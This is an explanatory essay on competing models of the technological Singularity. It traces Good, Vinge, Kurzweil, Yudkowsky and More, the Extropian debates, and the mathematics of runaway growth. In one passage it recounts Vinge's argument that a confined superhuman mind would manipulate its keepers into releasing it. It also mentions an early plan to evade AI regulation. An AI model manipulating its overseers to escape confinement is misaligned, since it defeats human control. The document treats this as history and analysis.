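# Two models of the technological Singularity: gradual abundance, or a rupture that requires intervention

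## What the two views of the Singularity claim

The technological Singularity is a predicted transition in which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress and human affairs stop following familiar patterns. Writers define it differently. The best-known forecasts place it in the first half of the twenty-first century. In most of them, artificial intelligence brings it about, though some also include a role for brain implants, biology or computer networks.

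People who expect the Singularity have disagreed since the 1990s about how it will come and what to do about it. In the gradual-abundance view, technology will keep accelerating without a break and will bring wealth, health and longer life without special intervention. The best-known advocate of this view is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. "Gradual" here means unbroken rather than slow, since Kurzweil expects the last stage to be extremely fast. In the rupture view, smarter-than-human AI will break with past trends, and the outcome depends on what people do beforehand. This view goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, and its best-known advocate is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

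### Where the idea comes from

The earliest source that both camps cite is Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human affairs could not go on as people know them. Ulam gave the remark one sentence, and he did not date the conversation or separate his own wording from von Neumann's. The remark was about the pace of change in general and did not mention intelligent machines.

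Good introduced machines into the discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument also doesn't establish how quickly machines would improve, or by how much. A machine might take an hour or twenty years to design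 a better one, and the improvement might be large or trivial.

Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine soon, but only on certain conditions, so he was neither an optimist nor a pessimist in the later sense. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Six years before, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had written that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Later writers did not always keep his conditions. Kurzweil (2005) uses Good's argument as an epigraph in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, but ends the quotation with a full stop just before the condition that the machine be docile.

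Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, combined Ulam's term with Good's argument. He dates his first published use of the idea to a January 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine, but the version that spread was his paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

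Vinge expected a break because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, but humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running the same experiments at much higher speed would differ from humans as much as humans differ from the lower animals, and could create still more intelligent minds in even less time. Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but said von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

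Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the Singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure somebody else made the advance first. He also did not trust confinement. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led to their release. He thought built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He counted human extinction among the possible results. Yet he also wrote that people have the freedom "to establish initial conditions". He compared this to starting an avalanche, and admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. In *Technological Singularity* (1993),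 a lightly revised version of the paper, the best outcome he could ask for was that humans become their own successors, in a golden age that still included progress.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

By the 2000s, the word "Singularity" covered several different predictions. In an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools and gave each a core claim and a more ambitious strong claim. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, has adopted this division.

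The core claim of the school he called Accelerating Change, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, is that the recent past is a poor guide to the future. People expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but technological change feeds on itself, so it is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim adds that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

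Yudkowsky assigned Vinge to the Event Horizon school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that technology is about to improve on those brains, making the future different in kind rather than just adding more gadgets. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. A person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move. By the same reasoning, only a superhuman mind could foresee what a superhuman mind will do.

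The third school, Intelligence Explosion, is the view of Good and Yudkowsky. It holds that technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that improves intelligence would create a feedback loop in which people with better brains, or machines with better designs, make the next improvement. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. Progress would then move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and produce minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before meeting a physical limit. This progress need not follow a smooth exponential curve.

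Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. He did not explain how the core claims do so, but the links are easy to infer. If technology accelerates, smarter-than-human minds will arrive sooner than people intuitively expect. If brains are the source of progress, better brains should change what progress can achieve, including progress in making brains.

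Yudkowsky illustrated the conflict with a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the creation of smarter-than-human AI and uses it to make predictions about 2099. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, which rules out such predictions, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because faster minds would push progress ahead of the old curve. The two strong claims are also hard to reconcile with each other, although Yudkowsky did not work this through. Saying that the loop will run all the way up to superintelligence is itself a prediction about a supposedly unpredictable future.

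The scheme works better for classifying claims than for classifying the people who make them. Vinge's 1993 paper extrapolates hardware trends to a date and describes both a feedback loop and an "opaque wall across the future". His view of unpredictability was also milder than the strong claim. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, his notes for a conference two years before Yudkowsky's essay, he wrote only that what comes after the transition is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before. Kurzweil is even harder to place in a single category.

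### What Kurzweil denies

The gradual-abundance view also predicts radical change. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil first defines the Singularity as a period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that human life, including death, will be "irreversibly transformed". He expects the non-biological part of human intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of the century. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which sets out his claim that each generation of technology helps to build the next, he wrote that progress "will literally get out of our control".

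Kurzweil denies that the curve breaks. Both texts say, in almost the same words, that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture" and that growth rates stay finite, however large. The change looks like a break only to an unenhanced human, who can no longer follow it. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) repeats that "singularity" is a metaphor and puts the event at about 2045.

Kurzweil also accepts Good's loop. He writes that machines will have access to their own designs and will improve them in a faster and faster cycle. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how the loop affects the trend. Yudkowsky holds that the old curve is no longer a guide once machines design machines. Kurzweil expects the curve to continue because of such machines. Human minds would at some point become too slow to sustain the acceleration, and the shift to non-biological intelligence removes that obstacle.

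The gradual-abundance view is therefore close to the strong form of Accelerating Change, and the rupture view is close to the strong form of Intelligence Explosion. Event Horizon belongs to neither view, and its strong form is a problem for both, because nobody can promise abundance or say which precautions would help if the future is wholly unpredictable. Both views also go beyond the schools by taking a position on whether the transition will be good or bad for people, which none of Yudkowsky's six claims does.

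### Continuity and steering

Writers on the Singularity often merge the question of whether change will be continuous with the separate question of whether it will go well without intervention. Vinge did so in his conference notes, where he distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He listed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoffs, which he found many reasons to be hopeful about, and he found it very difficult to be at all optimistic about a hard one.

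A transition that takes years leaves time to notice and correct mistakes, unlike one that resembles an earthquake. A soft takeoff can therefore make steering easier, but somebody still has to do it. Continuity doesn't guarantee much time, either. According to an article on AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts a continuous takeoff but still thinks an intelligence explosion "very likely". According to the same article, Yudkowsky has come to think that ordinary improvement of AI by humans may produce large enough leaps in capability before self-improvement gets going, in which case a jump would not require a feedback loop.

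The philosopher Max More, an early advocate of using technology to overcome human limits, separated the question of whether the Singularity would be a rupture from the question of whether it would require intervention. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a published exchange, he preferred to picture the Singularity as a "surge", rapid but not discontinuous, rather than a "wall" beyond which nothing can be foreseen. Kurzweil agreed that his own models imply at least a surge. More thought the surge would still require vast amounts of hard work, along with some wisdom and luck, and that people might destroy themselves first or turn against change. He also worried about "Passive Singularitarians", his term for believers who expect other people's work to bring the Singularity as a sudden salvation and feel excused from doing anything about the future themselves.

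In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and colleagues present the remaining combination, a break that people must prepare for. They begin from Good's argument and say their institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

| | Goes well without special steering | Depends on steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Change is continuous** | Kurzweil: acceleration carries a merged human-machine civilization forward | More: a surge, but one that takes hard work, wisdom and luck |
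| **Change breaks with the trend** | The "Passive Singularitarians" of whom More warns: sudden salvation through the work of others | Yudkowsky and colleagues: an intelligence explosion that may end in catastrophe unless people act first |

Two of the entries need qualifying. The Passive Singularitarians are a type that a critic described, not a school with its own text. Kurzweil's place in the table reflects his forecast more than his advice. He told More that he shared the antipathy to passivity and that technology is a double-edged sword, and *The Six Epochs* says that the Singularity will also amplify people's power to act on their destructive inclinations, "so its full story has not yet been written". He expects the new intelligence to grow out of human civilization and merge with it, so that no separate party arises whose goals would need checking. His confidence rests on this expectation,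 which someone could doubt while accepting all his curves.

The disagreement includes several narrower disputes, and a person may side with Kurzweil on some and with Yudkowsky on others. The disputes about continuity concern whether technological growth stays exponential or follows an equation that reaches infinity at a definite date, whether automated AI research speeds itself up or stalls as ideas become harder to find, and whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. The disputes about outcome concern how better AI would turn into wealth and how long that would take, and whether a good result comes by default or people could gradually lose their influence without a sudden break. They also concern what deliberate intervention could achieve, starting with Yudkowsky's early proposals for "Friendly AI".

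## How the split arose among transhumanists, 1998 to 2002

In the late 1990s, people on both sides of the later dispute belonged to the Extropians, a loose community of transhumanists, who want to use science and technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. By the summer of 2002, one of them, Yudkowsky, worked for an institute devoted to bringing about the Singularity and had concluded that Kurzweil did not understand what the word meant.

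### The Extropians and their email list

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) set out what the group stood for. More, the president of its Extropy Institute, defined "extropy" as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. The first of his seven principles, perpetual progress, meant seeking more intelligence, an indefinite lifespan and an end to political, cultural and biological limits. Self-direction, another of the principles, meant that individuals decide for themselves how to change and take responsibility for the results.

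Max More already worried that faith in God, the State or even extraterrestrials to solve humanity's problems made people passive. "Practical optimism" instead required them to create the future they hoped for. He also opposed central control, arguing that no group of experts can understand and run a whole economy, and that many voluntary experiments work better than one plan. An Extropian could therefore trust in continuing progress or try to change its course. A single project that settled the future for everybody would have been harder to reconcile with the principles.

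Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's idea on the Extropians' list for two weeks in September. The economist Robin Hanson wanted the group to test one definite claim. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors that do the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and that computers had sped up enormously over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might have been too weak to matter so far, but that once their combined power exceeded that of all human brains by a factor of thousands or millions, problem-solving might improve by a similar factor. Hanson answered that this might mean a doubling every two years, which he wasn't sure was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

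Finney also questioned whether superhuman minds would be completely unpredictable. In response to the popular analogy that humans would understand them no better than insects understand humans, Finney pointed out that insects do predict people in the few respects that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, and lice and cockroaches thrive in human company. People might likewise foresee some of what posthumans would do.

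Vinge, whose replies Hanson forwarded to the list, reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that it would make further progress harder to understand. He also ranked possible outcomes, but called the ranking foolish to bet on. He put a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems first, and no Singularity at all second, since people might never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up because, as far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" and would not defend his views on timing and speed.

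Hanson thought Yudkowsky had come closest to a coherent argument for explosive growth. Yudkowsky started from the premise that human researchers double the speed of computers every two years. If computers as capable as humans took over the research, they would need two years for the first doubling, one year for the next, then six months, and so on until their speed became infinite at a definite date. Hanson objected that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time. He also doubted that hiring twice as many hardware researchers would halve that time.

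Yudkowsky conceded that his scenario was an illustration and not a plausible forecast, but he maintained that progress would feed back on itself, so its rate would depend on how far it had already gone. He told Finney and colleagues why he believed in the Singularity: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." With the computing power of a human brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he expected to build a mind with superhuman scientific ability within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

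This did not answer Hanson, who had asked for evidence about growth and received an untested estimate of one man's ability. But it changed the subject from what would happen, which the others on the list were mostly arguing about, to what Yudkowsky could build.

### A deadline of 2010

Seven months later, Yudkowsky (1999) sent an email announcement, *LIST*, inviting people to join a separate list for "Singularitarians". He reported complaints that the Extropians did not talk enough about what to do now, and that those who did lacked the resources to act. The new list was for people who wanted to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible". He would vet every applicant but was willing to relax the standards for any millionaire with a passing interest. The rules allowed only brief mentions of philosophy, ethics and whether a given future was desirable in principle. Members who wanted to discuss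 those topics could return to the Extropians.

*SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a short email sent on 1 January 2000, announced a plan with a target date of 2010. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) called the plan an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future instead of projecting its course. The goal was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself to become more intelligent. It would use each improvement to redesign itself again, until it was intelligent enough to decide what to do next.

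The date came from the need to develop AI before nanotechnology, which at its most ambitious means machines that build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and "uploading", the transfer of a human mind to a computer, at 2040. He expected military nanotechnology to lead to a war that could kill everyone. AI therefore had to arrive at least ten years ahead of his estimate, and uploading would come too late to help.

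Yudkowsky planned to gain those ten years by having volunteers develop an open-source AI architecture, which programmers would use to make software cheaper and more reliable. The savings would attract companies, whose investment would speed up the research until a small project could run the final program on rented supercomputers. A non-profit Singularity Institute would pay for the first prototype and the last stage. He thought the project could start with about $100,000, with $300,000 on hand to keep it running for three years. He also wanted supporters to resist attempts to regulate AI and, if those attempts succeeded, to evade the rules.

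Yudkowsky justified all this by arguing that people should choose between actions by judging how good each possible future is and how much each action changes its probability. An action that cuts the chance of nanotechnological war from 30% to 20% can be worth taking even if it also makes a good outcome slightly less likely. The rule is reasonable, but his conclusions depended almost entirely on his estimates. Because he expected the world to end in war if nobody intervened, he wrote that people were in no position to be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". Neither the weapons nor the AI had arrived by the end of 2010.

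In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) added an ethic to the plan. An earlier definition, by someone else, had counted as a Singularitarian anyone who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky redefined a Singularitarian as someone who acts to make it more likely, which excluded people who only forecast it, however confidently. He classed the Singularity as a natural event, which happens because people make it happen, rather than as destiny, which comes whatever anyone does.

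A Singularitarian also had to be willing to share whatever fate the Singularity brought to most of humanity, which excluded anyone who wanted to become a god and leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky hoped for endless growth for every human being, but he did not insist that the shared fate be good. He wrote that even if superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating something better might still be a goal that people could share. Dying that way seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war.

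Yudkowsky argued that somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could only choose which came first. He wanted superintelligence sooner because it could at least have a conscience, and because 150,000 people died every day it was delayed. Although nanotechnology frightened him, he opposed banning it, because a ban would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists and would encourage politicians to regulate AI as well. At this stage, the intervention he wanted was to speed up development, and he opposed slowing it down as much as any other Extropian did.

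### From speed to safety

Although Yudkowsky feared extinction this much, in 1997 he did not ask what a superintelligence would want. He later reconstructed his reasoning in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the website Read the Sequences. If life has no meaning, he had reasoned, all outcomes are equally good, so that possibility can be ignored when making decisions. If life has a meaning, humans have failed to find it and need a superintelligence to find it for them. To the objection that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity, he replied that either this would be the right thing to do or there is no right thing to do, in which case nobody has grounds for objecting.

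Yudkowsky later saw several errors in this reasoning. He had treated value as an absolute amount that each outcome contains, when a decision depends on how the outcomes compare. He had also assumed that moral truth would compel any mind that discovered it, and that whatever compelled such a mind would be what humans mean by "right". A superintelligence might learn everything there is to know and still not care about people. Yudkowsky warned that he did not fully trust his memory of these arguments. His writings from 2000 support one part of his account, that fear of nanotechnological weapons made him want to move at full speed.

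Yudkowsky's outlook did not change when the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. In notes he had added to the *Plan* by April 2001, he explained that the Institute now intended to build the seed AI with a private research team, and that an open-source project and a whole AI industry might be unnecessary. He had dropped both because he thought he now understood seed AI better and could build it with fewer resources. He did not give safety as a reason.

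Yudkowsky became concerned with safety as well as speed. In the version of the *Principles* dated April 2001, he recalled having once been sure that a superintelligence would be super-ethical. He still thought this "probably true", but he no longer knew whether humans would recognise its ethics as kindness. "Friendly AI", his name for AI designed to have goals that benefit humanity, had complicated matters. The same version still recommended creating the Singularity as fast as possible. Two months later the Institute published his *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length attempt to work out how to design such goals.

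Yudkowsky made a larger change afterwards. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that he had avoided revising his plans for six years, until he saw that he had to stop and admit, "I don't know how to do this yet." A reader commenting on the essay placed this realisation in late 2002. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Shane Legg warned him that a group which insisted on solving safety first would probably lose the race to build powerful AI. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could see what the problem required without putting rivals and "the ticking clock" out of mind, although he had based his entire schedule on that time pressure eight years earlier.

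### Wall, runaway AI or surge

While Yudkowsky's idea of intervention was changing, More tried to clarify what people meant by "Singularity". More and Kurzweil began their February 2002 dialogue with three definitions that More proposed.

The first was the wall, or prediction horizon. Some people put it at a fixed date, often around 2035, while others thought it would recede as people approached it. The second was an "AI-Singularity", which More associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In this scenario, superintelligent AI follows immediately after human-level AI and leaves people behind, with no guaranteed place in the world, although in more optimistic versions the machines raise humans to their own level. The third was the surge, a historically brief transition to a life without ageing and with far greater intelligence. People could make the transition in stages and at different times,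 and More thought that very long lives would probably come before superintelligence.

Max More expected a surge, most likely around the middle of the century. He thought a single runaway AI was entirely possible, but that superintelligence was more likely to grow out of computer networks and their users, or out of closer links between people and machines. Yudkowsky was trying to build one of the happier versions of what More called an AI-Singularity. Both men, who had once been on the same mailing list, believed in action, but More envisioned many people improving themselves and their tools, with no decisive project for everyone to support.

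When More warned of "Passive Singularitarians", he had in mind advocates of longer life he knew who neither exercised nor ate well, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died. He thought people were most tempted to wait when forecasters gave a specific date for the Singularity and presented it as the inevitable result of other people's work. Kurzweil gave a date and came close to calling the Singularity inevitable.

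Kurzweil agreed about passivity but not about the risk that society might turn against change. He called halting progress "essentially impossible" and compared ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river, which the water flows around. He argued that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely disturbed his trends. In reply, More said that "highly likely" is different from "inevitable", and that the difference matters to people harmed by a local setback, such as a patient who dies because religious conservatives have stopped stem cell research. He also would not rule out a wider and longer setback, perhaps from a terrorist attack using a deadly infectious disease.

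Kurzweil's evidence was not enough to support the gradual-abundance view. If computing kept getting cheaper through two world wars, we have good reason to think the next crisis won't stop it. But the trend also continued while people used the technology to kill tens of millions. We can infer little about whether progress will go well from the fact that it is hard to stop, and Kurzweil did not quite claim otherwise. He told More that he expected the world beyond the Singularity to be "still infused with (our better) human values", and added that this was "what we need to strive for".

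### "How Kurzweil lost the Singularity"

That June, Vinge and Kurzweil (2002) answered questions from an online audience, including Yudkowsky, in *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*. A few days later, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that Kurzweil was trying to nudge the Singularity in a better direction by helping people understand it. Yudkowsky (2002) disagreed on two grounds in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*.

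Yudkowsky's first argument was that Kurzweil's model had no room for action. He called Kurzweil "a man with an idea" and not a man with a cause. In his account, Kurzweil won his argument when the audience accepted that the Singularity would happen. Any suggestion that a particular action would improve the chances of a good Singularity implied that without it the Singularity might fail or go wrong, which made the forecast look weaker. Kurzweil would therefore always argue against such suggestions.

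The chat gives this some support. When a programmer asked how to take part in research leading to the Singularity, Kurzweil answered that it would emerge from thousands of smaller advances and did not recommend any of them. Yudkowsky asked what moral imperatives would apply to the first team to build a self-improving AI. Kurzweil doubted that there would be such a clear threshold and offered "Respect your elders" as an imperative. Vinge took the question more seriously and said that arms races against the clock were the most likely to end in disaster, a warning that also applied to the *Plan*.

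Yudkowsky overstated his case when he wrote that Kurzweil's outlook kept him from seeing any possibility of influence. Four months earlier, Kurzweil had told More what people needed to strive for, and in the chat he called an unstoppable engineered pathogen a grave danger that would require antiviral technology in time. He saw things to do about dangerous technologies, but much less need to do anything about the goals of AI. When the host asked why superior minds should bother to serve unenhanced humans, Vinge quoted an answer that Yudkowsky had given a few years before: "They were designed originally to like us." Kurzweil answered that they would value their past, and repeated his view that the new intelligence would grow out of human civilization.

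Yudkowsky would give Kurzweil credit for altruism if Kurzweil urged students to enter relevant professions or paid for some research on modelling the brain. Either step would mainly have made the Singularity come sooner. A year after *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky was still blaming Kurzweil for failing to accelerate the Singularity as well as for failing to improve it.

Yudkowsky also accused Kurzweil of describing ordinary technological progress and calling it the Singularity. He found two of Kurzweil's statements bizarre. The first was that superhuman AI would arrive in 2029 but there would be no tear in "the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. The second came at a conference, where Yudkowsky asked him why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil replied that they were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky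 concluded that in Kurzweil's world, industry produces superhuman minds and then continues at exactly the same pace, as if they were one more product.

The year 2040 came from a question Yudkowsky had asked in the chat. Kurzweil had said the mid-2040s, which makes the gap longer and slightly harder to explain. Kurzweil argued that one machine able to pass for human would not transform the world immediately. There would have to be many more such machines, they would have to develop into superintelligences, and nanotechnology and other fields would have to mature. This is a coherent forecast of a slow takeoff, though he did not explain why minds so much faster than human ones would need about fifteen years.

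Kurzweil expected technological progress to accelerate. He told More that the doubling time of computing power had already fallen from three years to one over the twentieth century, and in his equations, computing power contributes to the knowledge that produces better computers.

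## Whether technological growth stays exponential or runs away

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both thought that progress feeds on itself, but feedback can produce very different curves. Growth is exponential, doubling at regular intervals, if its rate is exactly proportional to what has already accumulated. Strong enough feedback can instead produce a finite-time singularity, in which the quantity grows past any finite value before a definite date. Slightly different assumptions can determine which curve a model produces.

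### Kurzweil's law and its equations

Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, as Fisher and Severini (2025) describe it in *Making AI Inevitable*, each technology follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Its successor then starts a steeper S-curve, and together the curves produce continued exponential growth. Kurzweil's main example is computing, which moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Transistors took over when engineers could not make vacuum tubes any smaller and still keep the vacuum.

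*The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001), a published talk, says that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Doubling every decade does give about 20,000 years if each decade counts at its final rate, or about 15,000 if the rate rises continuously. But nobody has a way to measure a "year of progress", so the figure only restates the assumption that progress doubles every decade.

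Computing power can be measured, and Kurzweil wrote equations for it, which he presented in his exchange with Max More. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = aW

He also assumed that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

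dW/dt = bV

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, so W = W₀e^(abt), where W₀ is the starting amount. Computing power is a fixed multiple of knowledge, so it also grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time.

Kurzweil's data showed the doubling time getting shorter, so he added spending on computers, which he assumed to grow exponentially on its own schedule, as e^(gt). The equation for knowledge then becomes:

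dW/dt = ab e^(gt) W

The growth rate, ab e^(gt), now grows exponentially as well, so the solution is a double exponential, W = W₀ exp[(ab/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]. The formula printed in More and Kurzweil instead simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², and its growth rate increases only linearly. This looks like an algebra error, since Kurzweil's premises do lead to the double exponential he claimed.

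Kurzweil also fitted a true double exponential to twentieth-century computing machines. By that formula, the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled about every four years in 1900 and every 14 months in 2000, and will double every eight months in 2045. He put the human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much around 2023, and as much as all human brains together around 2049. He argued that even large errors in the brain estimate would hardly matter. On his curve, an estimate 100 times too low would delay the 2023 date by only about six years.

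The growth rate in this formula rises 3.4-fold per century, and the formula does not change when machines overtake people. Computing power contributes to knowledge in the same proportion in 1900, when people did all the designing, as in 2045, when machines might do it. Yudkowsky complained in 2002 that Kurzweil expected industry to produce superhuman minds and then carry on at the old pace, which is what the equations describe.

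### Moravec's objection

Moravec thought that Kurzweil's first assumption, V = aW, was too pessimistic. In an email of February 1999, which Kurzweil quoted to More, he pointed out that independent innovations multiply one another's effects. Suppose that a better algorithm halves the work, a better chip layout doubles the computation from the same number of gates, and a better circuit doubles the number of gates in a given space. Together they improve performance eightfold. If every addition to knowledge multiplies computing power in this way, then power grows exponentially with knowledge. Leaving out the constants:

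V = e^W and dW/dt = V, so dW/dt = e^W

The solution is V = 1/(t* − t), where V is computing power and t* is a fixed date. Computing power doubles each time the time left until t* halves, so it passes every finite value before t*. In his account of the exchange, Kurzweil notes that someone watching part of this curve might mistake it for an exponential.

Moravec did not fully believe his own assumption, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He and Kurzweil agreed that the truth lay somewhere between their two versions. They then looked for the weakest assumption that still led to infinity and found that V = W², a surprisingly weak one, was enough. Kurzweil could derive it from his own model by assuming that spending on computers grows with knowledge instead of following its own schedule, which makes total computing power proportional to the square of knowledge. With a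 small constant added, the equation becomes dW/dt = W² + 1. Its solution is W = tan t, which goes to infinity at t = π/2.

Whether growth is double exponential or reaches infinity therefore depends on why spending grows. Kurzweil held that better technology makes the economy grow, and a richer economy can spend more on computers, which seems to favour infinity, the version he rejected. He told More that the difference between a "wall" and a "surge" in the Singularity comes from "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". He preferred the surge and supposed that, if the other formulas were right, they would stop applying just short of infinity.

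### When growth reaches infinity

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out where the boundary lies. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, starts from the power law that economists commonly use, in which A is some measure of AI capability:

dA/dt = kA^p

Growth is exponential if p is 1 and slower if p is less than 1. If p is greater than 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With p = 1.1, each doubling takes only about 7% less time than the one before, but A still reaches infinity after about 15 times the length of the first doubling. Whether p is above 1 for AI research is an empirical question, which economists approach by estimating the returns to research effort.

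To cover other possible equations, Ord replaces the power law with any function f(A). A small gain in A takes a time equal to the gain divided by the current speed, f(A), so the total time for A to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). If this total is finite, there is a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

Some functions produce growth that is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. The simplest is A log A, which produces a double exponential. Successive doublings take times roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series has no limit, so the growth has no final date. Moravec had noticed that the singularity appears somewhere between V = W and V = W², a range he found hard to analyse. Functions like A log A lie in that range.

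Ord found that Kurzweil had preferred this equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, because he could not see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, in proportion to log A. Ord considers this plausible but thinks the range of suitable functions is narrow. Duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily slow growth below A log A.

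### The time that each round takes

These equations treat feedback as continuous. In practice, a better AI has to go through design, training and deployment before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time. If every round takes at least a fixed minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so growth can't reach infinity by that date, however large the gains are. For example, adding A² in each round gives only a double exponential, although the same rule in continuous time would give a singularity.

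Ord proves that a singularity occurs under exactly two conditions. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to infinity. Failing one condition can't be made up for by exceeding the other. He gives two examples:

- The nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, because the times add up to infinity.
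- The nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. There is a singularity, because these times add up to about 100 units.

For almost any practical purpose, the process without a singularity would be the more alarming of the two, even though it never reaches infinity. If A starts at 1, this process produces a number more than 600 digits long after four rounds, or about two units of time. The process with a singularity brings A to only about 3 in the same time. A is still only about 70 after some 50 units, halfway to the singularity.

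A more realistic illustration goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Ord gives a simplified version, which is the same sequence that Yudkowsky put to Hanson in 1998. AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. The first doubling takes two years, as it did under human researchers, so speed becomes infinite after 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

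Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips:

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Year, with no minimum | Year, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 times | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.875 | 4 |
| 9 | 512 times | 3.992 | 5 |

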